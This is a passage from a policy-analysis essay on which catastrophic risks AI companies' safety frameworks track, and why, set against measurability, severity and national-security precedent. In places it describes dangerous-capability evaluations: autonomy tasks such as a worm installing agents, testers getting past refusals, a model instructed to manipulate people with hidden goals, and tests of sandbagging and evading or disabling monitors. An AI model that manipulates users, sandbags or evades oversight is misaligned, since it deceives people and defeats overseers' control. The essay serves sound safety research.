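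The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review, appears to agree, stating that frameworks can help manage "certain risk categories that have a credible pathway to harm", but it cites only the Forum's report for this claim, so the claim is not independent support. The review also notes that deciding how much risk is acceptable is hard, especially for risks with wide societal impacts. This point is closer to the measurability explanation. The review does not treat societal harms as trivial, since it has separate sections on the labor market and human autonomy.

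If the type of harm decided the list, a sudden and severe risk should get on it even when the tests for it are poor. Autonomy is the best example. The Forum describes the risks from advanced autonomous behavior as "entirely novel" and says they lack established assessment frameworks, yet it counts them among the three areas on which companies are converging. Defenders of the measurability explanation have to treat autonomy as an exception or argue that companies expected tests to be developed later.

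Meta's 2026 framework is evidence for the measurability explanation, although it keeps the same four conditions and still does not add "measurable". It creates a group of "emerging" outcomes, which might be catastrophic but for which evaluation methods are too undeveloped to support a threshold. One of these is an attack in which AI directs a swarm of commercial drones to injure or kill people. Such an attack would be sudden and potentially severe, and Meta describes how it might happen. Meta also suggests a possible early test, in which a model tries to fly a simulated drone from down the street to a specific piece of furniture in a house. If the type of harm were enough to justify a threshold, this risk would probably have one already. Meta says it does not have one because the tests are not developed enough.

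Meta put the gradual loss of human oversight in the same group, as a subject for research, although it could have ruled the risk out as too slow. It expects to need new kinds of evaluation and monitoring, including analysis of how its own staff use its most advanced models. So although Meta's formal conditions are about the type of harm, which risks get a threshold depends on how well developed the tests are.

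A slow harm can still qualify under each of these lists, because Meta, OpenAI and the Forum all accept harms that are either sudden or irreversible. Meta mentions harms that "unfold gradually" as an example of what might fall outside its framework, but under its wording a gradual harm fails this condition only if a feasible remedy exists. Gradual disempowerment would meet the condition if the loss of influence were permanent.

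Meta also doesn't apply the idea of a single disaster very strictly. Its list includes large-scale fraud, in which AI runs scams against huge numbers of people. The losses accumulate victim by victim, as in a structural risk, and some victims may get their money back. But unlike a structural risk, fraud has a criminal behind it, whom a developer can try to detect and block. Meta may care more about whether there is an identifiable wrongdoer than about how fast the harm happens.

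Meta's 2025 framework also covered only outcomes that could arise "as a direct result" of developing or releasing a model. This restriction probably excludes more structural risks than any of the four conditions does. A model contributes fairly directly to harm when it helps someone build a weapon, but not when it lets thousands of firms cut their wage bills and political effects follow years later.

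### Risks that governments already handled

Institutions already dealt with weapons and cyberattacks when AI companies began listing catastrophic risks. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and criminal laws prohibit hacking. Armed forces and emergency planners grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as CBRN before AI companies adopted the abbreviation. A company writing its first list in 2023 could consult people who had spent their careers on these problems, but it could not have found a comparable agency for the risk that institutions would stop needing people.

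The frameworks show clear signs of this inheritance. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology refers to a new threat comparable to a "CDC Class A biological agent", a classification from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI also draws on feedback from the US government, where appropriate, when it decides which capabilities create a risk of severe harm. The Forum traces threat modeling to cybersecurity and national security. Analysts in those fields start with an adversary and work out what they could do, which suits terrorism and hacking much better than harms without an adversary.

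Emergency planning may also have influenced how companies define a catastrophe. The Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses the same two measures with higher thresholds. But the Forum also quotes the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose definition of a catastrophic incident includes extraordinary disruption to national morale or government functions. A definition like that would leave more room for harms to political life.

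The Forum suggests that the familiar risks have the further advantage of broad agreement among governments in different countries. Hardly any government would defend a terrorist's access to nerve gas. People disagree much more about how far workers should depend on the state, or how much influence citizens should have over it. A company that set a threshold for disempowerment would have to take a position on those questions.

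In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report their safety test results to the government. The order defined these models by the serious security risks they might pose, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to create CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These examples nearly match the standard list. For effects on workers, the order instead asked the Council of Economic Advisers for a report on AI and the labor market.

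The order also instructed the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to develop tools for evaluating whether AI could contribute to nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The government had chosen the risks before those tools existed, whereas the measurability explanation requires the tools to come first. This is a problem for the explanation at least where these tests are concerned. However, Anthropic had published its framework the month before, so the order cannot have produced the first company list. Officials may have borrowed from companies, or both may have listened to the same experts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but companies kept most of the categories.

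The UK government made a similar distinction in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers had been publishing bias benchmarks for years, so a lack of tests does not explain why the institute would not focus on bias. Severity might, because most people would consider a biological attack far worse than a biased answer. The change came too late to have influenced the earliest frameworks, so it is better evidence of how governments sort AI risks than of where the list came from.

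If national security decided the list, nuclear weapons should have the most secure place on it, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped them from their thresholds. Inheritance may explain why companies began with all four kinds of weapon, but not why some later dropped two. The lack of a usable test and the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material explain that better.

Autonomy also fits poorly, because no government department had long experience of AI systems escaping human control. The concern came from AI research, and Shah and colleagues quote the mathematician I. J. Good predicting in 1959 that machines would design better machines in an "explosion" of progress. Executive Order 14110 included loss of control alongside threats that security officials already knew.

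For the other categories, national security is hard to separate from measurability, because security agencies employ the people who know how to write the tests. The government's earlier interest in biological weapons may therefore have both put the risk on the list and made it measurable. The two explanations would make different predictions if a government made some untestable harm a security priority. Companies would still leave it out if measurability decided the list, but would add it if national security did. OpenAI's heading for harmful manipulation, which it added for regulators without defining tiers, partly fits both predictions.

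Another competing explanation is that companies preferred a list of rare disasters because it doesn't interfere with their ordinary business, whereas under a threshold for replacing workers, commercial success would count as a warning sign.

### Gradual disempowerment under OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's five criteria can be used to check whether measurability alone keeps a structural risk off a list. The table applies them to gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. OpenAI has not published such an assessment, so the results are an interpretation of the criteria's wording.

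| Criterion | How gradual disempowerment fares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a described path from AI replacing workers to people losing economic and political influence. It is unclear whether the path ends in a harm that OpenAI counts as severe. | Uncertain |
| Measurable | Tests can show whether a model does many jobs cheaply, but not how far people would lose influence as a result. | Fails |
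| Severe | Loss of influence is not death, grave injury or economic damage. | Fails as written |
| Net new | The tools of 2021 could not replace most human work. | Passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is slow, but people may lose the means of reversing it. | Passes if Kulveit and colleagues are right |

Gradual disempowerment therefore fails on severity as well as measurability. The income workers lose could still be well above OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 50% in an economy that produces $10 trillion a year, they would receive $1 trillion a year less. But the owners of capital would receive $1 trillion more, and total output could rise at the same time if AI made the economy more productive. OpenAI does not say whether a transfer from one group to another counts as "economic damage."

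Deaths would be less ambiguous. A state that no longer needed its citizens might neglect them so badly that thousands died, which would meet the definition. But this makes the causal path longer. It runs from AI to lost jobs, then to lost political influence, then to lethal neglect, and governments and voters could intervene at each stage. The need for outside actors does not by itself rule out a risk, and Meta acknowledges that its own paths to catastrophe often involve many elements beyond the model. Still, a tester must assume far more here than in a scenario where a terrorist asks for help with a known pathogen.

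Severity affects more than one of the five criteria, because OpenAI defines both "plausible" and "measurable" in relation to severe harm. If losing political influence does not count as severe harm, then showing how AI could cause that loss does not make gradual disempowerment a plausible risk, and a test that tracks the loss does not make it a measurable one. If OpenAI broadened its definition of severe harm to include a lasting loss of people's influence over their government, gradual disempowerment would meet the severity criterion and have a much better claim to be plausible. Measurability would then be the main remaining obstacle.

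Meta's 2025 conditions come close to showing this. Meta defined a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, and did not require deaths or a set amount of financial damage. Gradual disempowerment could meet that definition. The requirement for a threat scenario that can be simulated would be harder to meet, because Meta's scenarios described how particular actors might use a model to cause a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment would also have to count as a direct result of releasing a model. Measurability, or something close to it, therefore matters more under Meta's conditions than under OpenAI's.

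OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement suggests that it does not always apply its definition of severe harm strictly. It tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which might include humans losing control of the AI. This does not describe how thousands of people would die. If OpenAI were equally flexible about disempowerment, the severity requirement might not exclude it from the list. But self-improvement is also more practical to track, because OpenAI can compare a model's contribution with that of its own research engineers, and can restrict the work, which takes place largely inside the company. Comparing the two risks therefore supports both measurability and developer control as explanations for the list, and cannot show which mattered more.

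The definition of severe harm may also explain why gradual disempowerment is missing from OpenAI's Research Categories, since a capability belongs there only if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. Or nobody at OpenAI may have proposed it. OpenAI explained its decisions about nuclear weapons and persuasion because it was removing them from an existing list, but it had no earlier category for structural risks whose removal it would have had to explain.

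## Whether the tests existed before the categories

If companies listed risks because they could test for them, the tests should be older than the lists, but most are younger. Of six widely used benchmarks, the earliest came out in March 2024, almost six months after Anthropic published the first safety framework. In 2023 companies had only rougher methods. Experts questioned models by hand, and one research group ran a small trial of whether AI agents could operate without human help. A defender of the measurability explanation has to argue that these early efforts were enough to lead companies to list the risks.

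### Dates of the lists and the tests

The categories are slightly older than the first framework. In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to have experts attack their models to look for dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the experts would test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking and self-replication, as well as tool use and societal risks such as bias.

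Companies then wrote most of those headings into their own policies. In version 1.0 of its policy, dated September 19, Anthropic (2023) named CBRN and cyber threats as forms of misuse and added "autonomy and replication" as a second source of catastrophe. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) followed on October 30. OpenAI also announced four categories that month in *Frontier risk and preparedness*: cybersecurity, CBRN, autonomous replication and persuasion. It set thresholds for them on December 18 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

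The Seoul summit of May 2024 added little to the list. The companies' pledges, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), name no risk categories. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which mentions chemical and biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight, but not cyberattacks.

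The table sets these dates against the six benchmarks and a 2023 trial by ARC Evals, the group now called METR.

| Category | First listed | Public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | July 2023, White House commitments; September 2023, Anthropic | WMDP, March 2024; LAB-Bench, July 2024; Virology Capabilities Test, April 2025 |
| Chemical weapons | July 2023, White House commitments; September 2023, Anthropic | WMDP, March 2024 |
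| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Radiological in July 2023, White House commitments; both in September 2023, Anthropic | None of the six benchmarks |
| Cyberattacks | July 2023, White House commitments; September 2023, Anthropic | WMDP, March 2024; Cybench, August 2024 |
| Autonomous replication | July 2023, White House commitments; September 2023, Anthropic | ARC Evals trial, August 2023; METR's time horizon, March 2025 |
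| Automated AI research | September 2023, Anthropic, as a guess about later models; December 2023, OpenAI, with a threshold | RE-Bench, November 2024 |
| Persuasion | October 2023, OpenAI | None of the six benchmarks |

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, which stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. LAB-Bench covers everyday biology research, such as reading figures, searching databases and planning the steps of gene cloning. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment, often from a picture. Cybench contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. In RE-Bench, an AI agent works on seven open-ended problems in machine learning research that human experts have also attempted. METR's time horizon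 is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

The early scores on these tests are out of date. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, already approached the human baseline on LAB-Bench and sometimes exceeded it.

### What experts had found by hand

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had outside experts test it for dangerous abilities in much the same areas that later appeared on the lists. OpenAI (2023) described the results that October in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Testers researched questions about weapons using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours with no loss of accuracy. Security specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at turning them into attacks. The Alignment Research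 Center, the parent organization of ARC Evals, tried to get early versions to copy themselves and gather resources, with little success.

Anthropic concentrated on biology. Its staff developed quantitative tests while spending more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who learned to get past the model's refusals. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* reported that the best models could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge. RAND (2024) used a more controlled design to test models from the summer of 2023. Teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts scored the plans, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

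ARC Evals released its trial on August 1, 2023, seven weeks before Anthropic's policy. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four simple agents, built by connecting language models to tools, and tests them on 12 tasks relevant to surviving and spreading without human help. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) lists the tasks, which include finding a password in a file system, creating a Bitcoin wallet and targeting someone with a phishing message. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests were "not adequate to rule out" autonomous replication by agents in the near future.

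These experiments support a looser version of the measurability explanation, in which a risk only has to look testable when a company lists it. Anthropic comes close to stating this version in its policy, where it wrote that it had focused its tests on the dangers it thought would appear soonest and for which it expected "to be able to design reasonable assessments". OpenAI did not adopt a comparable criterion until 2025.

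However, Anthropic had already excluded structural risks on other grounds. The policy's first page limits catastrophic risk to large-scale devastation that an AI model causes directly. A footnote describes "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but out of scope. Anthropic therefore did not need to ask whether it could test for them.

The experiments also have a selection problem. Companies learned that biological risk was testable because somebody had already decided to hire biologists. OpenAI and Anthropic describe no comparable exercise in which, say, political scientists spent 150 hours working out which of a model's abilities might weaken citizens' control over their government. The early red-teaming is therefore decent evidence that the listed risks looked testable, but almost no evidence that the unlisted ones looked untestable.

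### How immature the tests were

Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that designing tests for dangerous capabilities was "still a nascent area of research". It was still developing its biological tests with outside specialists, and it expected to work with cyber experts on threat models and tests "in the near future". It also described "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the work on misuse, from which threat models were right to how to run a test.

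Only autonomy had a test that a reader could follow from beginning to end. Anthropic listed five tasks that it thought a human specialist could each complete in roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, and use it to install AI agents on barely protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic called the five tasks "placeholders" for the test it would run if it had to run one that day.

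This reverses the usual picture, in which biology is easy to test for and autonomy is hard. In September 2023, autonomy fitted the measurability explanation better than cyberattacks did, probably because of who helped with the policy. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the idea for such a policy and with particular help on the autonomy tests. The same small group had built tests for self-replicating AI and influenced the document that listed it. The test and the category may both have come from that group's worries about autonomous AI, without either leading to the other.

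OpenAI's beta framework had less in the way of tests, although it defined four levels of risk, from low to critical, for every category. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative", and its examples of tests appeared in a scorecard marked "illustrative", with letters in place of results. In one entry, trained biologists wrote instructions for making a biological agent. Some used GPT and a search engine, others used only the search engine, and the result was given as "X% vs X%". The scorecard also gave a sample rating of "low" to "unknown unknowns", which by definition nobody could have tested.

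The scorecard had nine entries for persuasion, five for autonomy, four for cybersecurity and three for CBRN. For persuasion, OpenAI imagined, for instance, measuring whether a model's political articles changed more minds than articles by people. The number of sketched tests is a crude measure, but OpenAI later dropped persuasion, the category with the most, which is some evidence against the measurability explanation. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a long commentary on the beta version, found the persuasion levels far too vague, though its author thought someone could assemble a good set of tests.

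Aleksander Madry led the OpenAI team that would do this work. Nine days before the framework came out, he said in a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023), that "there is not that much science in this space yet". The team was focusing on the four categories "for now" and was still hiring.

This record comes close to refuting the strict version of the explanation, which requires a working test to exist before the category. Two companies set out their categories while saying that they did not yet have adequate tests for them.

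### How listing can make a risk measurable

The lists may have greatly influenced the tests that came later. OpenAI gave three reasons for its categories, including that it could use specialists in each field to develop tests for that category. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a Senate forum that the company wanted to move discussion of catastrophic risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements". Anthropic's testing team also describes its work under the headings of cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems.

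Executive Order 14110 gave the US Commerce Department 270 days, until late July 2024, to launch an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to plan its own testing tools.

Some tests by academics and independent researchers came after these documents and were partly motivated by the risks they listed. The paper that introduced WMDP opens with the executive order's concerns about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The RE-Bench paper begins by noting that companies' safety policies single out automated AI research, and it criticizes the shortage of tests for it.

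If listing a risk attracts specialists and money, the state of testing in 2026 is a poor guide to why companies chose these risks in 2023. Biology and hacking look measurable today partly because people have spent three years learning to measure them. Gradual disempowerment may look unmeasurable partly because no one has made a similar effort. Its lack of tests would then be at least partly a result of its absence from the lists rather than the cause.

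But listing a risk does not guarantee a test for it. Nuclear weapons were on both companies' first lists, and the executive order called for tools to assess them, yet OpenAI removed its nuclear threshold in 2025. Testability may still have had more influence on which risks kept their thresholds than on which ones companies first named, though persuasion does not fit even this weaker claim very well.

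Testability also became a formal requirement before most companies wrote their frameworks. Under the Seoul commitments, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and most of the twelve companies in METR's comparison published their first frameworks after signing. This order fits the measurability explanation, although these companies could also have copied the categories from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies could also base thresholds on estimates of risk or on the context in which people use a model, instead of on capability tests, and this would have left some room for societal harms.

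In 2023 officials named the dangers and then ordered the tests, but by 2026 a test could decide what belonged in a legal category. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a US executive order of 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process that assesses a model's cyber capabilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency makes that determination.

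### Records that could settle the question

Published policies show which risks companies chose, but rarely which ones they considered and rejected. The most useful record would be an early draft of Anthropic's policy, or its correspondence with ARC Evals. If a draft included mass unemployment or the decay of democracy, and an editor removed it because nobody could test for it, that would be strong evidence for the measurability explanation. If such harms never came up, or an editor removed them because AI would cause them only indirectly, the difficulty of testing for them probably had little effect on the list.

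OpenAI may have relevant records. Under the beta framework, a team that wanted to change the list had to write up the evidence for and against the change and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. Records of any rejected proposals would show the group's reasons. At the time, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had publicly suggested another category for some mix of a model's general capability and its economic value. It raised the concern that such a model would put people under pressure to turn decisions over to it, and might take humans out of the loop. This risk resembles gradual disempowerment, and it starts from abilities that a laboratory could at least try to measure. OpenAI did not add the category, and its reasons would bear directly on the dispute.

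OpenAI's instructions to the GPT-4 testers and White House records of the July 2023 negotiations would also help. The instructions might show why OpenAI picked weapons, hacking and self-replication before it had any results. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* says the company supported including red-teaming in the resulting commitments, so the list that appears to be the government's may partly be the companies' own.

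Interviews with the people who drafted the policies would be easier to get but less reliable. OpenAI made measurability an official criterion in 2025, so the drafters may now remember applying it in 2023, before anyone had written it down.

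## Measurable risks left out and hard-to-measure risks included

Two cases in particular conflict with the explanation that companies choose which severe risks to list based on whether they can test for them. Researchers have measured AI persuasion in experiments with thousands of people, yet few companies set a threshold for it. Loss of control is much harder to test for, but the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and Meta's 2026 framework all include it.

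The table sorts six risks by how directly testers can measure the relevant ability and by how most company frameworks treat them.

| | Most frameworks include it | Most frameworks leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly direct tests | Biological weapons; cyberattacks | Persuasion; discrimination |
| Weak or indirect tests | Loss of control, broadly defined | Gradual disempowerment |

The measurability explanation correctly predicts whether biological weapons, cyberattacks and gradual disempowerment are on the list. The table omits nuclear weapons because the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison split evenly on whether to include them. Persuasion and discrimination suggest that having a test is not enough to get a risk onto the list, and loss of control suggests that companies will sometimes list a risk without a good test. However, these conclusions depend heavily on what counts as a test,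 and persuasion is harder to classify than it seems.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their opinion on an issue, talk to a chatbot told to argue for one side, and rate their opinion again. Researchers compare the change with that in a control group that did not talk to the chatbot. One of the persuasion tests OpenAI sketched in 2023 was similar.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several large experiments on political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich its answers were in facts, and less on the model's size or on tailoring the message to the listener. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In some experiments,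 AI was more persuasive than political consultants or people with an incentive to persuade.

These results show that persuasion can be measured, but they also make a threshold hard to set. Capability thresholds suit dangers that grow as models improve, and in Hackenburg's experiments model size was not one of the main factors in persuasiveness. A chatbot that changes people's minds with relevant, true facts is doing much the same thing as a good teacher, so a useful product could also get a high score for persuasiveness.

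Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, deal with this by separating manipulation from other persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can examine for themselves, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The researchers then distinguish two things a tester could measure, a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) and its efficacy (how far people change their beliefs or behavior after talking to it).

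Nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and those in the experimental groups then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model about public policy, finance or health. For one group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. For another, it had a hidden goal without those instructions and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group read information cards instead. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what the conversation added to a biased selection of facts.

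Participants then rated their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, first by committing in principle and then by committing money. The decisions included simulated investments and choices between dietary supplements (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

The model manipulated people when instructed to, and it changed both what they believed and what they did. The results varied by country and topic, and according to King the model was least effective on health. Success on one topic did not predict success on another.

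The most important result for safety frameworks is that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether they worked. Akbulut and colleagues had raised the possibility that, if tactics reliably predicted changes of mind, a developer could count the tactics in a model's output before release and skip the human participants. Without that link, testers have to recruit people, and probably have to do so again for each subject area and country. The published benchmarks for deception and manipulation don't remove this need, because they measure a model's behavior rather than whether people are taken in by it.

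Persuasion can therefore be measured, but doing so is slow and somewhat expensive, which may matter to a company that releases models often. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it wrote that frequent releases require "scalable evaluations", and it runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. An experiment with thousands of people would be hard to repeat for each release. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for dropping persuasion, but the difficulty suggests a version of the measurability explanation in which companies favor risks they can test cheaply and repeatedly.

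### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked list for two reasons unrelated to testing. The harm was not severe enough by OpenAI's definition, and many of the solutions lay with society as a whole.

The severity argument follows fairly easily from a definition that counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage. A chatbot that tipped a national election would cause none of these directly. The new government might later start a war or wreck the economy, but only after many other people had made their own decisions. OpenAI's explanation is short and includes no estimate of how much harm persuasion could do.

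OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its Research Categories, and it could have done the same with persuasion if it had believed that persuasion could cause severe harm and lacked only a good test. It didn't, which makes its stated reason, severity, more credible, although a company might cite severity when its real difficulty was testing.

OpenAI still addresses persuasion in other ways. Its framework refers to rules against using the company's products for political campaigning or lobbying, and to investigations of covert influence operations. OpenAI also continues to study how models persuade people and what relationships people form with them, including the effects on emotional well-being. These measures mostly govern how people use a model after its release. They don't require OpenAI to withhold a model for being too persuasive.

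Some persuasive abilities also remain in the frameworks under other names. OpenAI's research category for long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks", in which an attacker tricks people into giving up information or access. Meta lists personalized phishing on a massive scale as an ability that could contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack. In Meta's fraud scenario, an AI chooses victims, invents a personality and gradually wins their trust.

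Meta therefore covers a model's ability to win a stranger's trust when a criminal uses it to take money, but has no threshold for the same ability when a campaign uses it to win votes. The difficulty of measuring the ability can't explain this difference. Fraud causes a measurable financial loss, but political manipulation often doesn't, and people may disagree about whether it did any harm.

### Why Google DeepMind and the EU include manipulation

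Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for this, including some with human participants.

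Google DeepMind's definition covers only misuse, so it excludes a chatbot that slowly changes its users' opinions without anyone intending it. The effect must also be substantial and occur where the stakes are high. But Google DeepMind describes the result only as "large scale harm", with no mention of deaths or dollars, so political harm could qualify more easily than under OpenAI's definition.

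Google DeepMind says it chose its risk categories because early research pointed to them as the areas where significant or severe risks were most likely to arise. It has not committed itself very firmly on manipulation. King calls the threshold "exploratory", and in April 2026 the company added lower warning levels to its framework for CBRN weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. It may add more levels as its threat models develop.

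The contrast between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is probably the most informative evidence about persuasion. Both had worked on measuring it, but within half a year OpenAI removed it from its list of risks and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. They clearly differed in what they considered a severe harm. The comparison is imperfect because Google DeepMind had a new set of tests by September that OpenAI may not have had in April. Google DeepMind may have listed manipulation because it had found a way to test for it, which would fit the measurability explanation, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI removed a risk it had already been planning to test.

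In the EU, the law supplied a broader idea of harm. The AI Act's systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, alongside risks to health, safety and security. The full text of the Code of Practice, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN: a model helps people carry out attacks with such weapons, or contributes to accidents.
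- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The Code justifies including manipulation on the grounds that such abilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights". Undermining these would not be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The drafters also wrote that they had taken "international approaches" into account when choosing the four risks. Some of the overlap between the Code and the companies' lists therefore probably comes from borrowing, and is weak evidence about which risks anyone could measure.

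For each of the four named risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. The full text contains an exception that METR's excerpt leaves out. If a company identifies another systemic risk for which tiers are not suitable, it may use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A company could therefore treat the decay of democratic participation as a systemic risk without defining capability tiers for it.

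The Code points companies towards some hard-to-measure risks. When they list possible systemic risks, they have to consider examples that include economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. A company can't dismiss a risk under the Code just because it has no test for it, though the risk must still meet other conditions, such as being specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and having a significant impact on the EU market.

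Manipulation gets stricter treatment than these unnamed risks because the exception does not apply to it. The drafters required measurable tiers for manipulation in July 2025, before Google DeepMind had published its nine studies, and left companies to work out how to measure it. OpenAI's framework for regulators still has a heading for manipulation with no tiers under it, which seems inconsistent with the Code's requirement.

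Discrimination is easier to measure than manipulation, since testers can give a model many pairs of similar cases that differ only in a person's race or sex. Yet most frameworks leave it out, and it is not one of the Code's four named risks. The Code includes non-discrimination among the examples that companies must consider when drawing up their own lists, and it treats discriminatory bias and the tendency to "hallucinate" (present false information as fact) as possible sources of risk. One possible reason discrimination did not become a named risk is that the chairs who led the drafting expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies and understood systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, whereas a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one.

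Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to the Code's first draft, objected to these priorities, warning that risks with better recent evidence would probably get too few resources, or that companies would address them by examining the model while ignoring the context in which people use it. If so, better evidence did not lead to more attention for a risk. Discrimination is still a weaker counterexample than persuasion, because OpenAI and Meta could leave it out on the grounds that it is not severe enough or that older software already does it.

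### Why loss of control is hard to test

A biology test can concentrate on what a model can do, because the threat model already includes a terrorist who wants to cause harm. Loss-of-control scenarios include no such person, so testers also need to know what the model tends to do. A model that can disable its monitors is dangerous only if it tends to do so in some circumstances. These propensities are harder to establish than capabilities, because a model that behaves safely in a thousand tests might still act dangerously in an unfamiliar situation, or might have recognized that it was being tested.

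*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the concept of loss of control rests on weak foundations, because even people who write about it at length rarely explain what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without any AI gaining control of them. An AI far less capable than a superintelligence could cause such a loss just by disrupting the food supply.

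Chin and colleagues regard the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe as similar to what they mean by loss of control. Companies and the EU define loss of control more narrowly, as people losing control of a particular AI system. Gradual disempowerment is arguably already on the standard list under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one. The narrow definition is more practical because a laboratory can examine one system at a time. Measurability may therefore have influenced what companies mean by loss of control, even if it did not put the category on the list. But the narrow definition also came naturally to researchers who worried mainly about a misaligned AI, so its convenience for testers could be a coincidence.

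Meta's 2026 framework shows how a company can turn a danger as vague as people losing control of an AI into something it can test. Meta looks at two means of control it has today, its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation. It chose these because it considered the pathways to their failure "identifiable and measurable". It does not try to list the catastrophes that might follow a loss of control, many of which it considers impossible to foresee.

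Meta tests for these failures in two stages. Testers first check whether a model has the minimum abilities it would need, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or deliberately changing its performance on selected benchmarks when a test is designed to bring this out. They also check whether it can do a main task and a side task with conflicting objectives at the same time. If the model passes any of these checks, testers move on to more realistic tasks, such as finding out how its monitors work and then disabling or evading them without detection. Meta also counts the ability as present if it cannot rule it out with reasonable confidence.

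Meta adds tests of propensity because ability alone doesn't show what a model is likely to do. Its examples of acceptable results, which it expects to revise, are a score of at least 40% on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. Testers can measure these scores, but nobody knows how likely a model that scores 40% on MASK is to escape human control.

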